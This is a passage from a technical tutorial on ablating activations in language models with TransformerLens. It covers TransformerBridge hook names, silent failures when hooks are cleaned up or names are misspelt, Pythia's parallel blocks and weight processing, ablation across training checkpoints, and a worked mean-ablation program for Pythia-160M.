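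An in-place edit also affects any other code that uses the same tensor. In a sequential block, mid = h + Attn(LN1 h), and the model normally passes h itself to LN1, not a copy. If a hook at the input of LN1 returns a new tensor of zeros, it ablates only what the attention layer reads, and the skip connection still adds the original h. If the hook writes zeros into its input instead, h itself becomes zero, so the skip connection also adds zeros and the whole residual stream is ablated.

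In-place edits can also cause errors when PyTorch is tracking gradients. The commit history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* records this problem for Llama 4 and Longformer, whose own code edits some outputs in place. PyTorch forbids this on tensors that pass through backward hooks, so TransformerLens has to copy those outputs first. Copying is also the safest habit in a hook function:

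```
def zero_head(z, hook, head):
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, :, head, :] = 0
    return z
```

### Version 3.0 and the new hook names

Until 2026, the main class in TransformerLens was HookedTransformer, a single transformer implementation that contained all the hook points. To support a new kind of model, contributors had to reproduce its architecture inside the library. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes this as the project's biggest problem, because support for new models lagged and any difference from the original code could be a bug.

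Version 3.0, which came out on 17 April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge. It keeps the model's implementation from Hugging Face, the platform that hosts most open models, and puts hook points around its parts. An adapter for each architecture records which part is the attention layer, which is the MLP, and so on. Version 2.0 had supported about two dozen model families, and the Bridge started with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Loading one takes two lines:

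```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
```

HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that the next major version will remove it.

Relying on Hugging Face's code has drawbacks. The Bridge can stop a run partway but can't start one in the middle, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over blocks. A researcher who ablates the heads in block 10 one at a time therefore has to recompute blocks 0 to 9 for each head. The Bridge also uses slower, "eager" attention so that hooks can reach the attention scores. Its results differ by about 0.001 from those of the faster version that Hugging Face uses by default. Researchers measuring small effects should therefore use the Bridge for both the normal run and the ablated run.

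Most hook names changed as well:

| Activation | HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | `hook_embed` | `embed.hook_out` |
| Stream entering block 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
| Stream leaving block 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| Queries in block 5 | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` |
| Attention weights in block 5 | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` |

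The new names are more regular but easier to confuse. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` is the attention layer's output, while `blocks.5.hook_out` is the full residual stream after the block.

The documentation is inconsistent about whether the old names work on a newly loaded Bridge. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they become available only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`, but the TransformerLens migration guide and Larson's announcement describe them as working immediately. The June 2026 TransformerLens source code supports the second account, since it registers the old names when it creates the Bridge and adds them to the model's list of hook points without checking for compatibility mode. Larson expects the old names to last through version 3 but lists them as a candidate for removal in version 4, so the new names are safer for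 new code.

Compatibility mode also affects tensor shapes and weights. By default, it modifies the weights in place, which changes some activations but not the model's predictions. Reloading the model is the only way to recover the original weights, and the documentation warns against enabling the mode twice. With `no_processing=True`, the mode leaves the weights unchanged.

The shape matters most at hook_z, which holds the heads' results before the output matrix. According to the documentation, compatibility mode reshapes this tensor from (batch, position, d_model) to (batch, position, head, d_head), but the June source sets up the reshaping for every Bridge. If the tensor has only three dimensions, `z[:, :, 3, :] = 0` raises an error, while `z[:, :, 3] = 0` runs but zeroes a single number at each position instead of a whole head, so it is worth printing the shape before writing an ablation.

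### Attaching functions to a run

TransformerLens has four main ways to attach a function. The simplest, run_with_cache, attaches a recording function to every hook point, or only to those that names_filter selects, and returns the recorded activations with the logits:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter="blocks.5.hook_in")
h5 = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]
```

Researchers use `run_with_cache` to collect the values for mean, resample and counterfactual ablation. If they only need h[5], the residual stream entering block 5, they can pass `stop_at_layer=5` to skip the remaining blocks. `TransformerBridge` implements this with a hook that raises an exception at the start of block 5. The call then returns h[5] instead of the logits, and the cache contains nothing from block 5 onwards.

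The usual choice for ablation is run_with_hooks, which attaches the given functions for a single run:

```
logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", replace_with_mean)],
)
```

The first item in each pair can be a hook name or a function that takes a hook name and returns true or false. For example, `lambda name: name.endswith("attn.hook_out")` selects the attention output in every block.

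To keep the same hooks for several runs, a researcher can use a context manager:

```
with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", replace_with_mean)]):
    logits_a = model(tokens_a)
    logits_b = model(tokens_b)
```

`model.add_hook(name, function)` attaches a function that stays on the model until something removes it. With `is_permanent=True`, ordinary clean-up doesn't remove the function. This setting is useful for a change that should apply throughout an experiment, such as removing a particular direction from the hidden states.

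Several functions can share a hook point. They run in the order the user attached them, and each receives the previous one's result. If the activation is 3, doubling it and then adding 1 gives 7, but adding 1 first gives 8. HookPoint's `add_hook` method accepts `prepend=True` to put a function at the front, but the Bridge's `add_hook` does not. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, the project's guide for AI coding agents, warns that major PyTorch releases occasionally change the order of hooks. Functions at different hook points run in the order the model reaches those points, whatever their order in the list.

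The order also matters when combining an ablation with caching. A recording function that runs after the ablation stores the ablated value. If it runs before, it stores the normal value, but a later in-place edit can still change that value because the cache keeps a reference to the activation's memory rather than a copy. For example, if a researcher caches `blocks.4.hook_out` and then zeroes `blocks.5.hook_in` in place, the cached value usually becomes zero too, because the two names usually refer to the same tensor.

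When the input is a string, the Bridge by default adds a beginning-of-text token at position 0, even for models trained without one. This shifts every token of the text by one position.

During text generation, the Bridge's `generate` method normally runs the model on the whole prompt once and then feeds in only the newest token, reusing stored keys and values for the rest. A hook function therefore receives a tensor with all the prompt's positions on the first pass and a tensor with a single position on each later pass. `x[:, 0] = 0` zeroes the activations at the prompt's first token and then at each new token. `x[:, 7] = 0` works on the first pass if the prompt has at least eight tokens, but raises an error on the second.

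### Backward hooks

A forward hook runs while the model computes its output. A backward hook runs afterwards, when PyTorch works backwards from the loss to compute gradients. The backward hook receives the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and can record or replace that gradient. The model has already produced its output by then, so replacing a gradient with zeros isn't an ablation. Researchers mainly use these gradients to estimate the effects of many ablations without running each one.

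*The Hook System* includes an example that passes a backward hook to run_with_hooks, but with the default settings this hook never runs. The method performs only a forward pass and then removes its hooks, so they are gone before the user can call backward(). TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.hook_points* recommends setting `reset_hooks_end=False`, after which the user has to remove the hooks by hand. It is simpler to compute the gradients inside a context manager:

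```
with model.hooks(bwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", record_gradient)]):
    loss = model(tokens, return_type="loss")
    loss.backward()
```

### Hooks that stay too long or disappear too early

A hook added with `add_hook` stays attached to the model until it is removed. Suppose a researcher zeroes head 3, realizes it should have been head 5, corrects the function and reruns the notebook cell. The old hook is still attached, so the model now loses both heads. If the researcher then measures a "normal" run, that run is ablated too, and the effect appears to be zero. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` before each measurement removes leftover hooks.

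The opposite problem is that the Bridge's clean-up can remove temporary hooks that the user attached separately. In the June 2026 source, run_with_hooks records which hook points it used, and at the end it removes every temporary hook in the same direction from those points. The context manager does the same.

| Method | What it attaches | What the Bridge removes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `run_with_cache` | recording functions | all temporary forward hooks on the points it recorded |
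| `run_with_hooks` | the functions in the list | all temporary hooks on the points it used, in the same direction |
| `with model.hooks(...)` | the functions in the list | the same, at the end of the block |
| `add_hook` | one function | nothing, until `reset_hooks()` or another method cleans up that point |
| `add_hook` with `is_permanent=True` | one function | nothing, until the user removes it explicitly |

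Calling run_with_hooks inside a model.hooks context at the same hook point can spoil an experiment on backup heads. Suppose a researcher wants to know which heads in block 9 matter once head 3 is ablated. They ablate head 3 with model.hooks and, inside that context, loop over the other heads with run_with_hooks. The first run ablates two heads, as intended, but its clean-up also removes the hook for head 3, so every later run ablates only one. The code raises no error, and the results look plausible.

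The older HookedTransformer avoids this by recording how deeply each hook's context is nested, so it can remove only the inner context's hooks. With the Bridge, the researcher can pass both functions to `run_with_hooks` in a single list, or make the hook for head 3 permanent.

To see how later layers respond to an ablation, a researcher can record the activations of the ablated run by calling `run_with_cache` inside a `model.hooks` context. Without a `names_filter`, `run_with_cache` records every hook point and so removes every temporary forward hook in the model. A second run inside the same block then runs without the ablation. Opening a new `model.hooks` context for each run avoids the problem.

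Permanent hooks are harder to remove than the documentation suggests. The API reference, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, recommends `reset_hooks(including_permanent=True)`, but the Bridge's reset_hooks in the June source has no such argument, so the call fails. Removing the hook directly from its hook point works:

```
model.get_hook_point(name).remove_hooks(including_permanent=True)
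```

### Misspelt names

If a name passed to run_with_hooks matches no hook point, the Bridge in the June 2026 source skips it without an error or a warning. The model then runs without the ablation, so the measured effect is exactly zero. This looks like a finding that the component doesn't matter, and real components often produce that finding too. The same thing happens with an unknown name passed to the context manager or a filter function that matches nothing.

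The other methods do reveal the mistake. With an unknown name, add_hook raises an AttributeError and get_hook_point returns None. Before an experiment, one line is enough to check a name:

```
assert name in model.hook_dict
```

This check is useful whatever version is installed, because the library is changing quickly and a later release may have changed the behaviour. For example, Larson's announcement listed the loading options n_devices and n_ctx as removed, but by June the code accepted both again.

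A hook function may not run even if its hook point's name is valid. Some hook points are off by default to save memory or time. For example, `hook_mlp_in` works only after a call to `set_use_hook_mlp_in(True)`. If `run_with_hooks` is called with `stop_at_layer`, hooks in the blocks it doesn't reach won't run either. The most reliable check is to have the hook function count how often it runs.

If every logit is exactly the same after an ablation, the hook probably either didn't run or returned nothing. Replacing an activation almost always changes the logits at least slightly, even when the component is unimportant.

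### Plain PyTorch hooks and nnsight

Simple ablations don't require TransformerLens. This code zeroes the MLP write in block 5 of GPT-2, using only PyTorch and the Hugging Face model:

```
def zero_mlp(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

handle = hf_model.transformer.h[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(zero_mlp)
logits = hf_model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The code is about as short as the TransformerLens version, and it is safer because a misspelt module name raises an error and `handle.remove()` removes only the one function. The code also works on models for which TransformerLens has no adapter.

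Plain hooks are limited to the inputs and outputs of modules. A forward hook can replace a module's output, and a forward pre-hook can replace its arguments, according to the source code of tdhook, another hook library. Neither can directly reach a value that a module computes and uses internally, as often happens with attention weights. Sometimes the value is also the input to another module, so a pre-hook on that module can replace it. But if several parts of the model use the value, the researcher has to change the input of each one, which works only if all of them are modules.

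The user also has to know how each model is built, because module names differ between architectures and a module may return a tensor, a tuple or a list. In the first GPT model, for instance, the block crashes if its attention layer returns a tuple instead of a list. TransformerLens's adapters handle these differences, so code written for one model often runs on another with few changes.

A third option is nnsight, a library from the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research project at Northeastern University. The user opens a tracing block and assigns new values to module outputs as if they were ordinary variables, instead of writing a hook function. nnsight makes the assignments when the model reaches those modules, and the changes end with the block. It works with PyTorch models in general, and recent versions can also access individual operations inside a module's code. It can also send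 experiments to the project's servers, which helps with models too large for the researcher's own hardware. Like plain hooks, it normally uses each model's own module names. Users also have to learn when the code inside a tracing block runs.

| | TransformerLens | Plain PyTorch hooks | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | those with an adapter | any PyTorch model | PyTorch models in general |
| Names | mostly shared across models | each model's own | each model's own |
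| Attention weights | a named hook point | only if a module outputs them | accessible in recent versions, sometimes with extra work |
| Removing a change | by hook point, which can affect other hooks | one handle per function | automatic at the end of the block |

TransformerLens is most useful for work on heads and attention weights, or for comparing several models. A plain PyTorch hook is enough to remove what one layer adds to the residual stream in a single model, and it has fewer ways to fail silently.

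## Pythia models in TransformerLens

Many of the experiments described so far used Pythia, a family of open language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, introduced the family to study how language models change with size and over the course of training, and put a consistent design ahead of the best possible performance. There are eight sizes:

| Model | Layers | Width (d_model) | Heads per layer | Width of a head (d_head) |
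|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 |

Each model's name gives its approximate total parameter count, including the embedding and unembedding matrices, which hold most of the parameters in the smallest models. Only 18.9 million of the 70M model's parameters are outside these matrices.

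The number of layers varies across Pythia models and doesn't always grow with model size, so the same layer number can fall at a different relative depth in two models. Layer 8 is halfway through the 1B model but a third of the way through the 410M model. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", they used layers 3 to 5 in the 160M model, 6 to 10 in the 410M model and 4 to 8 in the 1B model. Ablating one head isn't comparable across models either, because it removes an eighth of an attention layer's heads in the 1B model and a fortieth in the 12B model.

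Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, in the same order. Biderman and colleagues trained a second model of each size on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. This version has 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times.

This makes Pythia convenient for ablation. Researchers can compute mean activations over the text the model trained on, and when an ablation has different effects in two model sizes, they can rule out different training data as the cause. They can also repeat the ablation at 154 points during training. To check that a result isn't a quirk of one training run, they can use the PolyPythias, 45 further runs with nine random seeds at each of five sizes, according to EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* model card.

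Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. A researcher can therefore remove a direction from Pythia's embedding weights without changing how the model turns its final hidden state into logits.

### Hook sites in a parallel block

The attention and MLP layers of a Pythia block both read the block's input, and the block adds both outputs to it. For block 5 of the 160M model, the main hook sites are:

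| Activation | Hook name | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the block | `blocks.5.hook_in` | (batch, pos, 768) |
| Attention layer's write | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 768) |
| MLP layer's write | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 768) |
| Stream leaving the block | `blocks.5.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 768) |
| Each head's value vectors | `blocks.5.attn.v.hook_out` | (batch, pos, 12, 64) |
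| Each head's result before the output matrix | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` (also `attn.hook_z`) | (batch, pos, 12, 64) |

The last two sites have the same shape, but a position means something different in each. Zeroing a head's value vector at "Mary" stops later tokens from copying anything from "Mary" through that head. Zeroing the head's result at "Mary" removes what the head writes there, but later tokens can still copy from "Mary" through it. If the hook zeroes every position, the head's result is zero in both cases.

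Dahiya and Blondin used the value site to test whether the heads they suspected of promoting the wrong name were copying it. They replaced these heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had the other name in that position, changing nothing else. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name. The right name's lead over the higher-scoring of two wrong names (the repeated name and one absent from the prompt) rose by 0.972 logits in the 160M model, 0.596 in the 410M model and 0.212 in the 1B model.

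With plain PyTorch hooks, it is easy to ablate the wrong activations when targeting value vectors. GPT-2 and Pythia both compute queries, keys and values with a single matrix, but GPT-2 puts all the queries first, then all the keys, then all the values. According to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.neox` module, Pythia's matrix groups them by head, with each head's query, key and value side by side. Zeroing the last third of the matrix's output therefore ablates every head's values in GPT-2, but the queries, keys and values of heads 8 to 11 in Pythia-160M. TransformerLens splits the matrix correctly for each architecture.

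Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the position, instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. `embed.hook_out` therefore holds only the token's embedding, and zeroing it removes the token's identity but not its position.

### No stream between attention and MLP

In a sequential block, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention layer has added its output, and TransformerLens exposes this intermediate state as `hook_resid_mid`. Pythia's parallel blocks never compute this state. A researcher could add the attention output to the block's input by hand, but no layer reads that sum, so there is no activation to override. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* describes a separate class for parallel blocks that omits this hook.

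Because `run_with_hooks` skips unknown names, code that ablates `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` in GPT-2 may run on Pythia without ablating anything.

A researcher can change only the MLP's input in Pythia by hooking `blocks.5.ln2.hook_in` and returning a new tensor. In Pythia, this hook point receives the block's original input, whereas in GPT-2 it receives the residual stream after attention.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes `attn.hook_out` both as the residual stream after attention and as the attention layer's output. Only the second is correct. The block module maps the old name `hook_attn_out` to `attn.hook_out`, and `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) reproduces the source code for models that compute queries, keys and values together. That code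 applies the hook to the result of the output projection and never adds the residual stream to it.

A researcher can confirm this on any Pythia model:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
total = (cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]
         + cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_out"]
         + cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_out"])
print((total - cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]).abs().max())
```

The result should be close to zero. If `attn.hook_out` held the whole stream, the sum would count the block's input twice.

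### The first position

TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text token by default because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state, according to a comment in its source code.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The head can still write almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token with a small value vector. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

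Ablating a sink can affect the whole prompt. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9, and that token's value vector is zero. If an ablation changes the first token's key so that its weight falls to 0.5, the other tokens' total weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the head copies five times as much from them. The same can happen at every later position and in every head that attended mostly to the first token.

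The vectors at position 0 are the same for every prompt, so overwriting them deletes no information, and all of the resulting damage is what Li and Janson call spoofing. This damage can still be large. In Armstrong's experiment on Gemma-2-27B, leaving the first token unablated prevented most of the damage to ordinary text.

Mean ablation with a separate mean for each position leaves position 0 unchanged, because the mean of identical vectors is the same vector. A single mean for all positions overwrites it, and the state at position 0 can distort that mean. If one entry is 1,000 at the first token and 0 at the other 19 tokens of a prompt, its mean is 50, and the ablation inserts 50 where the model normally has 0. It is safer to leave position 0 out of both the average and the ablation, for example by using only `x[:, 1:]`.

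That slice is correct only if the beginning token is at index 0. If the tokenizer pads shorter prompts on the left, their beginning token comes after the padding.

The problem remains without the BOS token (`prepend_bos=False`), because the first word of the text moves to position 0 and heads may use it as a sink instead. Ablating "When" in the Mary-and-John prompt would then both remove the word and disturb the heads that use it as a sink, and the measured effect would mix the two.

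### Value biases and zero ablation

A newly loaded TransformerBridge uses the model's weights as Hugging Face stores them. The older HookedTransformer rewrites the weights by default on loading, and compatibility mode does the same for a Bridge. This rewriting doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can change the effect of ablating part of the model.

One reason is the bias in each head's values. As Penzai's *gpt_neox* notes in its list of the architecture's features, Pythia's linear layers all have biases. Let n[s] be the stream at position s after LayerNorm has centred and rescaled it, but before it applies its learned scale γ and offset β. A head's value vector is

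```
v[s] = W_V (γ ⊙ n[s] + β) + b_V
     = W_V (γ ⊙ n[s]) + b              with b = W_V β + b_V
```

The vector b is the same at every position of every prompt. If w[t,s] is the attention weight from position t to position s, the head's result before the output matrix is

```
z[t] = Σ w[t,s] v[s]
     = Σ w[t,s] W_V (γ ⊙ n[s]) + b · Σ w[t,s]
     = z'[t] + b
```

The last step holds because the weights sum to 1. The head therefore always writes the constant W_O b, wherever it attends. *further comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, concludes that this constant has nothing to do with the individual head. Weight processing removes b from every head and adds all the constants to the layer's output bias instead, a step that TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes as making each head's output easier to interpret:

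```
b_O(new) = b_O + Σ W_O b               (summed over the layer's heads)
```

Suppose an attention layer has two heads whose outputs are single numbers, and ignore the output matrix. For head A, z′ is 1.1 on this prompt and 0.9 on average, and b is 5. Head B outputs 2 and has no bias. The layer's original output bias is 0.5.

| | Raw weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Head A's result | 6.1 | 1.1 |
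| Layer's output bias | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Layer's write, normal run | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Layer's write, head A zeroed | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Layer's write, head A set to its mean | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Layer's write, whole write zeroed | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing head A removes the constant 5 with raw weights but not with processed ones. Mean ablation gives the same result with both sets of weights because the raw mean of 5.9 includes the constant. Zeroing the whole attention write at `attn.hook_out` also gives the same result with both, because the output bias has already been added at that point.

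The mean has to come from the same version of the model that the researcher ablates. Inserting the raw mean of 5.9 into the processed model would count the constant twice and give 13.4.

Processing can make zero ablation harsher, even though it spares a constant that later layers may rely on. The size of the change depends on how far the head's result normally is from zero. If z′ averaged −4 instead of 0.9, the head's mean would be 1 with raw weights and −4 with processed ones, so zeroing the head would change more in the processed model.

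Editing the attention weights can also give different results with raw and processed model weights. Suppose head A attends to two tokens with attention weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their values without the bias of 5 are 2 and −1. If a hook sets the first attention weight to zero after the softmax, only the 0.3 remains. With raw model weights, the head writes 0.3 · (−1 + 5) = 1.2. With processed model weights, it writes −0.3 and the output bias still adds the full 5, for a total of 4.7. Masking the attention score before the softmax avoids this difference because the remaining attention weights then sum to 1.

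Zeroing a head in HookedTransformer with its default weights may therefore give different results from zeroing it in a newly loaded Bridge, even with the same model and prompts. A paper that zeroes heads should state which weights it used.

### Centring and directions

Processing also centres everything that writes to the residual stream, so that each vector written has mean zero. This doesn't affect the output, because every layer in Pythia reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, use the same fact to speed models up. They move the centring into earlier linear layers where the network's structure allows it, then replace LayerNorm with the faster RMSNorm without changing the model's function.

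For directional ablation, however, centring can matter. Take the state h = (5, 1, 0), which becomes (3, −1, −2) after centring, and remove one of two directions:

| Direction removed | From the raw state | From the centred state | Same after LayerNorm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −2) | no |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, 3, 0) | (1, 1, −2) | yes |

In the second row, the two results differ by 2 in every entry, which LayerNorm removes. In general, let u be a direction of length 1 and **1** the vector of all ones, and let m be the mean of h's entries. The two results then differ by

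```
m·1 − m (1·u) u
```

LayerNorm removes the first term. The second disappears only if m is zero or u is orthogonal to **1**, meaning u's entries sum to zero.

In a wide model, this usually makes little difference. For a random direction, **1**·u is typically around 1, so the visible discrepancy has a length of about |m|, where m is the average entry of the state, and the state is usually much longer than that. The effect is larger if the stream has a large mean or the chosen direction has mostly positive entries. Subtracting the mean of u's entries from u and rescaling it to length 1 removes the discrepancy. A difference of means computed from processed states needs no correction, because both averages are already centred.

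Finally, processing centres the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the same number from every logit at a given position. This shift changes each token's logit but cancels in logit differences and in the softmax, so probabilities, loss and KL divergence stay the same. For example, if a head adds 1 to every logit, ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by 1 with raw weights but leaves it unchanged with processed weights.

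The same reasoning applies to other ablations. In this table, "same" means that the probabilities agree up to rounding:

| Ablation | Raw and processed weights |
|---|---|
| Resampling or patching a head from another prompt | same, if both runs use the same weights |
| Zeroing the whole stream at some positions | same |
| Zeroing an MLP write or a single neuron | same |
| Zeroing a head's value vector at one position | different, because raw values include b |
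| Zeroing the output of a LayerNorm | different, because processing moves β into the next layer's biases |

### Ablating checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens. TransformerLens can load any of these checkpoints by its step:

```
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
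    "EleutherAI/pythia-160m",
    checkpoint_value=3000,
)
```

The step must be one with a saved checkpoint, so 2,500 won't work. The argument `revision="step3000"` loads the step 3,000 checkpoint by its branch name on Hugging Face, and `checkpoint_index=13` loads it by its position in the list of checkpoints, counting from zero. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 70m* model card, step 143,000 is identical to the model that loads by default.

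A head keeps its layer and number throughout training, so a researcher can follow it from one checkpoint to the next. Its average output changes as the model learns, so mean ablation needs a new mean at every checkpoint. Following a head by number doesn't work across separate training runs. Dahiya and Blondin compared two GPT-2 models that differed only in their training run and found the head that suppresses the repeated name in a different place in each.

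Their main experiments concern the period early in training when Pythia models prefer the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160M model chose the right name over it on only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling. The dip below 50% appeared in all nine PolyPythia runs they tested. To find out where in the prompt the cause lay, they took the random replacement they had used at the second "John" and repeated it at three other positions. The table gives the change in the logit difference between Mary and John:

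| Position | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The token after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The effect of ablation changes sign only at the second "John". Early in training, the model does better without the state at that position, but by the end it depends on that state. The signs are more informative than the sizes because the normal logit difference also grew, from −0.753 to +3.790, so ablation had a larger difference to remove in the final model.

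Single heads explain part of the reversal. In the final 160M model, head 9 in layer 8 lowers the logit of the repeated name, and replacing its output with an average reduces the logit difference by 2.66. The head's attention from the final token to the second "John" rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin also copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, which raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. Other components must account for the rest of the recovery.

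The same reversal occurred at the second "John" in the 6.9B and 12B models, where the effect of replacing the state went from +0.837 and +0.434 early in training to about −4 at the end. The evidence for particular heads covers only the 160M, 410M and 1B models. The change is also hard to time precisely because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Dahiya and Blondin therefore used a separately trained 160M model with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and found its low point at step 2,850.

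Tigges, Hanna and colleagues reported more stability in 2024. Dahiya and Blondin summarise that work as showing that a model's broad algorithm for a task can stay the same across training and scale even while the components that carry it out change. The two findings are compatible because the dip in the released Pythia models comes within the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps. Ablating the final model can't detect this early dip, and a head that matters at one checkpoint may have a different role, or none, at another.

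## A complete ablation on Pythia in code

The program below replaces one hidden state in Pythia-160M with an average and measures how this changes the model's choice between two names. It can run on a laptop. `pip install transformer_lens` installs the library, but on Python 3.8 or 3.9 it can only install version 2, which has no TransformerBridge.

```
import torch
from functools import partial
from itertools import permutations
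from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("EleutherAI/pythia-160m", device="cpu")

def make(names):
    text, right, wrong = [], [], []
    for a, b in permutations(names, 2):
        for giver, other in [(b, a), (a, b)]:
            text.append(f"When {a} and {b} went to the store, {giver} gave a drink to")
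            right.append(model.to_single_token(" " + other))
            wrong.append(model.to_single_token(" " + giver))
    return model.to_tokens(text), torch.tensor(right), torch.tensor(wrong)

tokens, right, wrong = make(["Mary", "John", "Tom", "Sarah"])  # (24, 15), (24,), (24,)
ref_tokens, _, _ = make(["James", "Alice", "David", "Laura"])  # (24, 15)

def logit_diff(logits):                          # (24, 15, d_vocab)
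    row = torch.arange(len(logits))              # (24,)
    last = logits[:, -1]                         # (24, d_vocab)
    return last[row, right] - last[row, wrong]   # (24,)

baseline = logit_diff(model(tokens))             # (24,)

SITE = "blocks.5.hook_in"
POS = model.get_token_position(" John", tokens[0], mode="last")

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(ref_tokens, names_filter=SITE)
mean = cache[SITE].mean(dim=0)                   # (24, 15, 768) -> (15, 768)

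def ablate(x, hook):                             # (24, 15, 768)
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, POS] = mean[POS]                        # (768,), the same for every prompt
    return x

ablated = logit_diff(model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(SITE, ablate)]))
effect = ablated - baseline                      # (24,)
print(baseline.mean().item(), effect.mean().item())
```

`torch.set_grad_enabled(False)` stops PyTorch from storing the intermediate results it would need for gradients, which saves memory. `boot_transformers` then loads the raw Hugging Face weights in 32-bit precision.

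`make` writes the prompts. Four names give 12 ordered pairs, and either person can be the giver, so there are 24 prompts. The right answer is always the person who isn't giving. `to_single_token` looks up a name's number in the vocabulary and raises an error if the name takes more than one token. Each name needs a leading space because " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens. Since every name is one token long, all the prompts have the same length, and the repeated name is always at the same position.

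The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the giver. If an ablation removes all the model's information about which name appears twice, both prompts produce the same logits. The right and wrong answers are swapped between the two prompts, so their logit differences cancel. An average logit difference of zero after the ablation therefore means that the model has completely lost this information.

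For each prompt, `logit_diff` subtracts the wrong name's logit from the right name's at the last position. The first call gives the baseline.

`SITE` and `POS` select the hidden state to replace. In the first prompt, John is the giver, and `get_token_position` finds the last "John". That token is at position 10, counting the beginning-of-text token as position 0, so the program replaces h[5,10].

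The next two lines compute the replacement. The reference prompts use four other names, so no test prompt contributes to its own replacement. `names_filter` limits the cache to one activation, and averaging over dimension 0 leaves one vector per position. Adding `stop_at_layer=6` would skip the last six blocks, but `stop_at_layer=5` would stop the run too early to cache `SITE`.

Every reference prompt also repeats a name at position 10, so the mean keeps the information that the name is a repeat but removes which name it is and where it first appeared. Dahiya and Blondin's random vector also removed the information about repetition, so their result for this position may differ from this program's.

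Finally, `run_with_hooks` repeats the baseline run with `ablate` attached, and the subtraction gives one effect per prompt. All 24 effects are worth looking at, as well as their mean.

### Hook bodies for other ablations

The functions below take the positions and the replacement as arguments, so each works at any layer. `pos` can be a single position, a list such as `[4, 10]`, or `slice(1, None)` for every position after the beginning token.

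```
def zero(x, hook, pos):                          # x: (24, 15, 768)
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, pos] = 0
    return x

def mean_ablate(x, hook, pos, means):            # means[name]: (15, 768)
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, pos] = means[hook.name][pos]
    return x

def resample(x, hook, pos, source, rows):        # source[name]: (24, 15, 768)
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, pos] = source[hook.name][rows][:, pos]  # rows: (24,), one donor per prompt
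    return x

def remove_direction(x, hook, pos, u, m=0.0):    # u: (768,), length 1
    x = x.clone()
    h = x[:, pos]                                # (24, 768) for a single position
    x[:, pos] = h - ((h @ u) - m).unsqueeze(-1) * u
    return x
```

`functools.partial` fills in the extra arguments:

```
rows = torch.randint(len(ref_tokens), (len(tokens),))          # (24,)
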